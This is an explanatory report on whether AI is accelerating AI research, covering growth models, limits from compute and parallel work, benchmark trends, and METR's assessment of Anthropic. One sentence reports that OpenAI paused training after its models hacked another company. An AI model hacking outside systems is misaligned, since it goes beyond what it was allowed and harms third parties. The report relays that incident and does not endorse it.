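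Davidson and his co-authors acknowledge that such bottlenecks are important, but they show that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. They also note that an economy only just past the threshold might take many decades to reach the singularity, much as the doublings at r = 1.05 add up to 29 years instead of 7.7. The six-year figure is therefore best read as an example of how fast the loops could run if nothing slowed them. Cunningham and colleagues, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), leave it to later work to estimate from data whether progress would keep accelerating by itself in a model with economic feedback.

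The steady US growth that Clancy pointed to is a reason to doubt the 13 percent figure, since machines surely took over more than that share of tasks in the same period. The comparison isn't exact, because earlier machines did not do research, but it suggests that the tasks people still did held growth back, an effect the Cobb–Douglas form leaves out.

### Limits on running research in parallel

All these models also assume that enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast, and that duplicated effort only raises the number needed. With λ at 0.5, ten thousand times as many researchers make progress a hundred times faster, and a trillion times as many make it a million times faster. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*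 (2026).

Trammell gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them, test them and then start again with what they have learned. A good simulator of the production line would let many engineers test changes at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelisation technology, and in his model they set a ceiling on how much research effort a field can use at any moment. Systems that coordinate teams of AI agents are an example from AI research.

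The outcome then depends on how fast this ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, research can still speed up as in the standard result. If it rises more slowly but still faster than technology in general, growth still becomes explosive but takes longer. If it rises more slowly still, full automation of research may only lift growth to a higher steady rate. Past growth in algorithmic efficiency and research effort can't show which will happen, because there have seldom been enough researchers for the ceiling to limit progress.

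Two things would limit how much large numbers of AI researchers could speed up research. First, some steps in an experiment must wait for earlier ones, so a company with more chips can run more experiments at once but can't finish any one of them sooner. Second, researchers must avoid repeating each other's work and combine what they find. AI systems have some advantages in coordinating this way, since copies can share code and records of experiments without years of training. Trammell expects the switch from people to AI to raise the ceiling on research speed a great deal, but only once. Raising it further after that is a research problem like any other.

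Copies of today's AI models also tend to think alike, as Lambert observed in his own work. Trammell says a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Future AI teams could be more varied than human ones, and individual AI researchers could become much more capable, so a limit on useful numbers would not necessarily limit overall progress. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time and measuring when extra agents stop helping. Hardly anyone has tried to measure this limit, so his argument widens the range of possible speeds but doesn't establish which is likely.

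### Compute as a bottleneck

AI research also needs experiments, and experiments need compute. If millions of AI systems doing research share a fixed number of chips, most of them might have to wait for a turn. That depends on how well thinking can replace computation in research. A careful researcher might learn as much from one small experiment as a careless one does from ten large ones, but even the best ideas eventually need testing.

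Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. Suppose researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of compute. If σ is 2.6, firms that want the same results at the lowest cost use about six times as much compute per researcher. If σ is zero, they keep the ratio the same, because each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute and more would be of no use.

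The key threshold is 1. The table shows what happens to useful research effort when the number of researchers grows and compute stays fixed, with both inputs starting at equal weight in the standard formula.

| Increase in researchers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 2 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 2 times | 1,000 times | 250,000 times |

When σ is below 1, even an unlimited number of researchers can't get past a fixed ceiling, which is twice the starting level in this example. There is no ceiling when σ is 1 (the Cobb–Douglas case) or higher.

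In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out what this means for software that improves itself on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires λ to be larger than β, which is the same as r being above 1. If σ is exactly 1, the condition is stricter, because compute takes part of the weight that λ had. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as technology advances. Human researchers alone would then have been enough to cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu think is fairly implausible.

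They estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their first version compares pay with the price of compute and gives σ = 2.58, which would mean that researchers could easily make up for a shortage of chips, allowing a software explosion. Their second version counts experiments close to the size of the company's largest models and gives σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically no different from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments, which would practically rule out a software explosion.

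The two versions give opposite answers for the same spending because they measure the price of compute differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that compute becomes ten times cheaper while the largest models come to need a hundred times as much of it. One full-size experiment then costs ten times as much as before. Suppose also that a company spends a growing share of its research budget on compute. With prices measured per unit of compute, the company has shifted its spending towards the input that became cheaper, which suggests that compute can replace researchers. But if the price that matters is that of an experiment, the company has spent more on compute even though it became more expensive, which suggests that the company could not do without it.

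Neither estimate deserves much weight. They rest on 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every firm always used a third as much compute for research as for training its models, a ratio taken from one press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The staff numbers also don't separate researchers from people in sales or administration.

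The idea behind the second version is still plausible, since a method that works on a small model can fail on a large one. But if AI researchers got much better than people at predicting large-scale results from small tests, they could run more useful experiments on the same chips, and compute would limit research less. The stock of chips is also growing. Davidson and his co-authors cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity has doubled every seven months since 2022. If data centre construction continued at that pace, research could speed up considerably even if compute strictly limited it.

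### From capability to output

Even if all these obstacles turn out to be weak and AI capability rises very fast, output might rise much more slowly. Amdahl's law, which Lambert applied to AI agents, holds for production too. If AI can instantly do 90 days' worth of a 100-day process, and the other 10 days don't change, the process can run at most ten times as often.

Jones, whose equation opened this section, applies the same reasoning to the whole economy in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He calls the tasks that hold back the rest weak links. He observes that today's desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as people had available in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can do a huge calculation in an instant, but a person still has to decide which calculation is worth doing. Jones thinks it distinctly possible that AI will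 eventually raise US growth above its steady historical rate. But AI would have to take over the vast majority of the weak links first, which would delay the large gains.

Software makes up about 2 percent of the US economy, so if σ between software and everything else is 0.5, an unlimited supply of free software would raise output by only about 2 percent. With the same σ, an unlimited supply of something that makes up 90 percent of the economy would raise output tenfold, as in the 100-day process. The last few tasks add the most to output. Going from 90 to 95 percent raises the limit from ten times current output to twenty, and going from 95 to 99 percent raises it to a hundred.

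Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, fitted a model of this kind to US history. Productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster in tasks that machines do than in tasks that people do. Over thirty years, a 3-point gap multiplies the machine's productivity relative to the worker's by about 2.4. Much of the benefit of automation therefore comes after the machine takes over the task, as it keeps improving. Jones and Tonetti attribute around half of past growth to automation, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary by Markus' Academy, an online seminar at Princeton. Their paper is preliminary, and they warn that the numbers may change.

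Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future give much lower numbers than the six-year singularity. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) reports one in which AI makes output 4 percent higher by 2040 and explosive growth might become detectable some time after 2100. That would add an average of less than 0.3 percentage points to annual growth between 2026 and 2040. In the fastest scenario, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), every machine improves as fast as computer chips have, and growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040. That rate is extraordinary, but the economy would still take just under six years to double, longer than the four-year doubling that Christiano calls a slow take-off. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones and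 Tonetti assume.

Both groups of economists accept that bottlenecks slow growth and that automating more tasks relieves them. Their main disagreement is over how quickly AI will take over the remaining tasks. If AI took over half of them every two years, the limit on output would double every two years, and weak links would hardly slow the economy. The limit would hardly move if some tasks stayed with people for decades because customers insisted on it, the law required it, or robots remained clumsy. Past automation was slow, but if Besiroglu is right that AI could take over many tasks at once, history is a weaker guide to the speed of automation than to the strength of the bottlenecks. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) presents Jones as giving strong reasons to expect modest effects for a decade or two, but those reasons depend on AI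 taking over the remaining tasks gradually.

Slow growth in total output doesn't protect the owners of what AI replaces. In the 100-day process, a firm that sold the first 90 days of work would lose nearly all of its revenue, even if the customer's output rose only a little. That money would go to customers through lower prices or to whoever controlled the last ten days. The effect on wages depends on further assumptions about which tasks workers can move to. Growth models of this kind also generally assume that people and equipment move to new uses immediately, so they leave out the losses from idle staff that turned the software firm's closure into a net loss.

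Weak links do give AI one way to lower output directly. Jones points out that breaking a single link can stop the whole chain, for instance if someone used AI to hack the financial system. Under the formula that made free software worth only 2 percent of output, losing software does far more damage than that. An attack that disabled 90 percent of the economy's software would cut output by about 15 percent, and one that disabled 99 percent would cut it by about two-thirds. Such an attack needs AI that is very good at one task, which may exist many years before AI that is good at nearly all tasks.

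## What past trends in compute and capability show

The growth models need data on how fast AI has improved and how much extra compute and research that took. People often draw different conclusions from the same charts, partly because three patterns are easy to confuse.

On a steady trend, a measure rises by the same amount each year, such as 10 points, or multiplies by the same factor. On an accelerating trend, the yearly rise grows, for example from 10 points to 15 and then 22. A discontinuity would be a jump of, say, 40 points in one year after many years of 10. A steady trend can still be very fast, since anything that quadruples each year is about a thousand times larger after five years. Feedback from AI to AI research should eventually accelerate the trend. A discontinuity would surprise even people who had watched the trend closely. A trend can also change pace once and then hold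 the new pace, which looks the same as continuing acceleration for the first year or two.

### Compute and algorithmic efficiency

Training compute is the clearest case of a fast, steady trend. The compute used to train notable AI models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 each year, according to an estimate cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025).

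Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure because nobody observes it directly. Researchers compare models from different years to estimate how much less compute newer methods need to reach the same result. Anson Ho and others estimated in 2024 that the compute needed had fallen 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated 3.5-fold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated 6-fold a year, with a range from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. Their method depends on how much a fixed training recipe gains from extra compute, and they had enough data for only three families of models, all from Meta. Two of the families implied yearly gains of 4-fold and 5-fold, and the third implied 20-fold.

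This uncertainty also affects the growth models, because their estimate of λ/β depends on how fast efficiency has grown. A range of 1 to 50 easily includes ratios on both sides of the threshold.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where the 22,000-fold gain came from by removing improvements from a small modern language model and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the improvements they tested made training only 7.9 times more efficient than with the LSTM, a common language model design before 2017. Multiplying their separate effects would have given a 21.7-fold gain.

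They trace most of the remaining gain to changes that help more as developers use more compute, mainly the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. In their experiments, a modern transformer was about 8 times as efficient as an LSTM at reaching a modest accuracy and 29 times as efficient at reaching a stricter one. If that pattern continues up to the amounts of compute used in 2023, even an early transformer is 352 times as efficient as an LSTM. A better balance between model size and training data adds a factor of 3.7, and everything else adds a factor of 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and the two changes that depend on compute account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. A developer using very little compute may have gained only about 20-fold, which is less than better chips would have brought in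 ten years.

That weakens forecasts in which AI progress accelerates without more compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that efficiency doubled three times while research effort doubled twice. The ratio of efficiency doublings to effort doublings, λ/β, is then 1.5, which is enough for acceleration. But if only one of the three efficiency doublings would have happened without more compute, the ratio for research on a fixed stock of chips is 0.5, and progress slows.

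A company that owns a huge number of chips could still benefit immediately from a new method that works best at scale. Progress would then come in rare leaps, and a few design changes did produce most of the past gain. Such a method would be hard to spot, because in a small test it might look unremarkable or even worse than the old one. The evidence for all this comes from models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a tiny fraction of the size of today's models, so the large factors are extrapolations. The evidence also stops in 2023, before developers learned to train models to reason at length.

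### Measures of general capability

Most benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, are too hard for every model when they first appear and too easy a year or two later. Ho and colleagues combined 38 of them into one scale, and Epoch AI uses the same method for its regularly updated Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D, and the model's score is

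score = S(α × (C − D))

Here S is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent, and α (alpha) describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

The best models improved almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and the pace has been steady since. Epoch AI estimates it at 14 points a year since September 2024, and it was about 16 points a year between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. (GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores about 126 and Astra 167.) A likely reason for the speedup is reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That would make it a one-time change. The speedup itself is somewhat uncertain, because the test Ho and colleagues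 used to detect acceleration also found it in 38 percent of simulated histories that contained none.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in a more familiar unit, human working time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people on a set of tasks and defined a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. They found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, though later estimates are closer to four months.

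The post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers have been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, but the compute used for it can't grow faster than the rest of the compute budget for long. If its share of compute starts at 1 percent and grows tenfold a year, it reaches 100 percent after two years.

It is hard to tell whether growth in the time horizon has slowed, because METR has too few tasks long enough to test the best models. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR could therefore estimate only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least 16 hours", with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Its estimate for an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, was 12 hours, twice the record set two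 months before, but with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact.

METR's time horizon trend has held up better than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. At a doubling time of four months, an error of that size shifts the date of a milestone by only about five months. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also don't dispute the exponential growth. But they found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take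 30 minutes, so the step from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at work that requires judgement. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

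This supports Witkin's earlier objection, in *Against the METR graph*, that the original tasks could all be scored automatically and seldom punished mistakes, unlike most jobs. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked at research work inside OpenAI. The length of task that AI completed there 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Four months is a short period, and staff may hand over messier work as models improve. Still, a 16-hour horizon doesn't necessarily mean AI can do any two days of office work.

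The strongest sign of recent acceleration comes from Anthropic's internal data, which METR examined between August and October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on the company's own version of the ECI, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the increase to AI's help with research. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, that the earlier pace may have been unusually low, and that Anthropic removed most of the key evidence before publication.

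The pattern depends on which models one counts. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one can argue from released models alone for a single step up with Mythos and no other change of pace. The trend accelerates when unreleased models are included.

### Why scores on single tests jump

Scores on individual benchmarks have risen much more abruptly than the index. ARC-AGI-3 tests models in unfamiliar puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation reported a best score of 0.5 percent in March 2026, 30 percent in July and 63 percent in September. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score was about 5 percent in July 2025. Fourteen months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on a corrected version of the set.

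The ECI formula shows how steady progress can produce such jumps. Suppose capability rises by 15 points a year, and a benchmark has a difficulty of 160 and an α of 0.4.

| Month | Capability | Score on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 150 | 2% |
| 8 | 155 | 12% |
| 12 | 160 | 50% |
| 16 | 165 | 88% |
| 20 | 170 | 98% |

The score goes from 2 to 88 percent within a year, although capability improves at a steady pace. With the same α, an index that rises 17 points in fourteen months takes a benchmark from 5 to 98 percent, just like FrontierMath. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose faster than that. The index would rise by only about 7 points in under six months, so either scores on this benchmark rise about twice as steeply with capability, or Astra improved faster at such puzzles than in general. OpenAI's launch page quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation calling Astra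 "a meaningful step change in frontier-model performance", but on the ECI, Astra is roughly where the trend would put it. The software around the model also matters, since Astra scored 99.9 percent on the same day with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed.

AI's ability to do tasks without writing out its reasoning is a better candidate for a real leap. Using data up to April 2026, researchers had predicted that the time horizon for such tasks could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* finds that Astra's is probably already 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solves nearly all of the test tasks, but it suggests that two years or more of expected progress arrived at once.

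Many real tasks have thresholds too, because one mistake can spoil the result. An AI that gets each step right 95 percent of the time finishes 0.6 percent of 100-step tasks without error. Raising its accuracy per step to 99 percent increases that share to 37 percent, and raising it to 99.9 percent increases the share to 90 percent.

### How often other technologies have leapt ahead

AI Impacts has looked for discontinuities, or sudden leaps, in the history of technology. It measures a leap by how many years the same advance would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. If a record had been rising by 2 points a year and one invention added 50, the leap was worth 25 years. The most striking case is nuclear weapons, which an early estimate put at about 6,000 years of progress in explosives, according to Discover Magazine.

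AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, lists ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. The 2020 update, *Discontinuous progress in history*, covers 37 trends. Ten events in 37 trends probably overstates how common such jumps are, because AI Impacts started with cases people had suggested as discontinuous and dropped the weaker ones before collecting data. One event can also show up in several trends.

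The LessWrong post *a prior for technological discontinuities* tried to avoid that selection by starting from a list of 50 technologies. It counted 12 with big discontinuities. Its guess was that a thorough check would confirm a third of them, or 4 in 50, and that even this might be too high. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts also puts the default chance of a large leap quite low. It found the arguments for AGI being an exception uncompelling, "but not decisively so".

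These base rates are less reassuring than they seem. AI Impacts measures jumps in years of progress at the previous rate, so a jump has to be far bigger to count when the trend is already fast. At 15 ECI points a year, the ten years of progress needed for even a moderate discontinuity would be 150 points, more than three times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. A new model could therefore improve by the size of that gap overnight and still fall well short of the threshold, though that would matter little to firms and workers.

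### How long compute can keep growing

If AI progress depends heavily on compute, it can't outlast the growth of compute by much, and compute can't keep growing by a factor of 4.1 a year for decades. If a training run costs $1bn and a dollar buys 40 percent more compute every year, a developer would have to spend about $215bn on a run after five years to stay on trend, and $46tn after ten, which is more than the United States produces in a year. Investors would have to provide much of that money before they knew whether the model would earn it back.

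Electricity could run short sooner. Even if chips become 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, a data centre that draws one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, would need more than 600 gigawatts after six years. That is more than the United States uses on average.

Whitfill and colleagues modelled how slower growth in compute would affect AI progress. They assume that compute drives progress both through larger training runs and through the experiments that lead to better algorithms. The growth rate of the time horizon is then proportional to that of compute, so if one halves, the other does too. In 2025, OpenAI projected that its compute would grow more slowly after about 2028. In the model, this slowdown means that AI able to do month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029.

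As a check, the paper compares AI models of different sizes within two families and finds that the horizon rose with compute roughly as its own model requires, though with some flattening at the top. The paper assumes that compute is the bottleneck, which rules out an explosion driven by software alone, so its result isn't evidence against one. Past data can't settle the matter either, because compute grew quickly throughout the period they cover, and nobody has yet seen how AI progresses when compute stops growing.

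### What a point of capability is worth

Even a perfect forecast of the ECI would not be enough to predict economic losses. Ho and colleagues concede that the meaning of a given capability score is unclear, and their scale does not measure a model's speed or cost. The economic value of a one-point gain can also vary greatly with the starting score. Suppose an insurer will let AI settle claims only if it gets 99 percent of them right. Improving from 60 to 90 percent would save the insurer almost nothing, but improving from 98 to 99 percent would save most of the claims department's wages.

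The damage would therefore depend on where such thresholds lie. For example, 100 trades might each lose most of their customers once the ECI reaches a certain level, with the index rising by 15 points a year. If the levels are spread evenly over 60 points, about 25 trades lose most of their customers each year. If half of the levels fall within the same 5 points, 50 trades do so within four months, even though the index rises at the same rate. The benchmarks in the index can't be used to tell which case is closer to the truth, because most of them test mathematics, coding and reasoning, and few resemble a whole job.

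## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

AI companies now use their own models to write code, run experiments and suggest what to try next. That saves their researchers time, but it doesn't necessarily lead to self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if companies stop adding human researchers and compute. That happens only if better AI adds to research effort faster than further improvements get harder to find.

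*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 paper by nine economists, proposed a test of whether AI's contribution to AI research is enough to keep progress accelerating. The economists tentatively concluded that this feedback is still too weak but is getting stronger. Two months later METR, where two of them work, reported that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before. Both findings could be right, because feedback too weak to sustain an acceleration can still speed up progress a great deal.

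### The strength of the loop

The test follows an improvement around a loop. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to a company's research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. In the economists' model, acceleration sustains itself if

(g_A / g_R) × ε_RC × ε_CA > 1

The return to research, g_A / g_R (λ/β in growth models), is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Research effort includes human researchers, AI researchers and the compute for experiments. The research response, ε_RC, is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by one percent. The capability response, ε_CA, is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by one percent. Because the three numbers are multiplied together, a very low value for any one of them is enough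 to stop the acceleration.

The economists estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so the return to research is 1. To estimate the capability response, they compare training compute with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. Doubling compute goes with a gain of about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling efficiency has the same effect. The capability response in their formula is 6.5 because they treat each extra ECI point as the same proportional gain in capability. If efficiency triples and training compute roughly quadruples each year, this value implies a gain of 16 points a year, in line with the best models' recent gains of 14 to 16.

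They had almost no evidence on the research response, so they calculated how large it would have to be to reach the threshold. If the other two numbers are 1 and 6.5, one more ECI point must raise research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

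Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. A year later, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, well short of 15 percent.

Suppose a company doubles its algorithmic efficiency, which adds 4.5 points to its models' scores. With a return to research of 1, the next doubling takes the same time only if research effort has also doubled. If each point raises research effort by 9 percent, 4.5 points raise it by only about half, so the next doubling takes longer unless the company hires more people or buys more chips.

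With feedback of this strength, the model still implies that efficiency eventually grows more than twice as fast as it would without AI's help, as long as human researchers and compute keep growing steadily. If they stop growing, progress slows. The pace of progress alone is therefore not enough to tell which side of the threshold a company is on. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* makes the same point with a different model, and adds that self-sustaining acceleration may at first be too slow to notice.

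### How much the answer depends on the inputs

The economists doubt every number in this calculation. In a note on the paper, published by METR, two of them call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft". Changing only the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, within the range of published estimates, can reverse the conclusion. In each row of this table, research effort triples every year.

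| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 0.7 | 23% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

A response of 9 percent is far below the threshold in the first row but above it in the last. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is growing faster as a result, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

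The capability response depends on the assumption that better algorithms can substitute for more compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important past improvements mainly helped large training runs, which casts doubt on this assumption. But companies may have found these methods because they were looking for ones that work at large scale. If chips became scarce, human and AI researchers would have a reason to look for methods that work on small runs.

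The research response is the most uncertain of the three. The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also measures only staff output, and research needs compute too. By one estimate, researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. In the Cobb–Douglas formula, making researchers four times as productive then raises total research effort by only about 60 percent, or 3 percent per ECI point, which would be too low for every row of the table.

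They also suggest working out the research response from company spending. Rough estimates from 2023 imply that one more ECI point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of a model. Multiplying that percentage by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers gives the research response. The response would reach 15 percent only if that share, which no company publishes, were between half and all of the budget.

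An average over 16 points can also understate the recent response. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first 10 points made research 1.5 times as productive and the last 6 brought the total to fourfold. The response would have been 4 percent per point over the first 10 and 18 percent per point over the last 6, and the second rate is above the threshold. The economists expect this kind of pattern because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

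### What the companies report

The most detailed company figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Anthropic rated its research and development work on Epoch AI's automation scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" a task if it can do most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. In August, Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. It either led or collaborated with people on more than 90 percent of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously.

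The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was, so Anthropic relied on its own product to evaluate that product. A small improvement in the AI can also move a task from "collaborates" to "leads", so the share of tasks Claude leads may rise much faster than its usefulness.

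The share also doesn't directly measure how much faster research has become. If the tasks that Claude leads used to take 26 percent of the time and now took none, and nothing else changed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The actual gain could be smaller, because people still supervise those tasks, or larger, because Claude also helps with most of the others.

Counting code has similar problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, from research, which includes deciding what to try. It reports that code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* notes that human review of that code has become the bottleneck. But Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own view, argues that the increase is still informative.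 Suppose engineers had spent half their time on other work that strictly limited their output. Faster coding alone could then have at most doubled that output. An eightfold rise means that AI also helped with the other work, or that engineers now write a lot of code they wouldn't have thought worth writing before. In the second case, the extra code would add much less to research.

Some evidence suggests that AI is getting better at research decisions too. Anthropic compared what Claude and the company's human researchers chose to do next in AI research. Claude models from 2025 made the better choice about half of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. The comparison measured single decisions, so it provides little evidence about whether an AI could choose a good research programme and stick to it for months.

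Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. The fourfold figure came from a poll of 130 research staff in March 2026, according to gentic.news. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. People are also poor at judging how much AI speeds them up. By October, users of Anthropic's best internal model were estimating a twelvefold gain in informal polls.

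OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. The company chose the definition and made the measurements itself, so the claim shows that AI can do substantial pieces of research work but not how much faster OpenAI's models improve. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused some training after its models hacked another company. Such pauses can offset some of the time AI saves.

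### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on more evidence than any of these figures, because METR had 11 weeks of access to unpublished test scores, training data and staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though METR considered that number very uncertain. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

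AI helped mostly by assisting researchers, and contributed little by working entirely on its own. METR treated staff estimates of a twelvefold speedup as very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little thought and speeding up individual researchers doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. If the estimates were right, most of the individual gains would not have carried over to the finished models.

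Anthropic had been more cautious in August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast as it would have been without it. METR instead compared the company's pace with its own past pace. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, progress without that extra help would be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI has made it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even so, METR thought the August report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

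The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a warning threshold. The threshold is met when overall progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI research automation is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already met it. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

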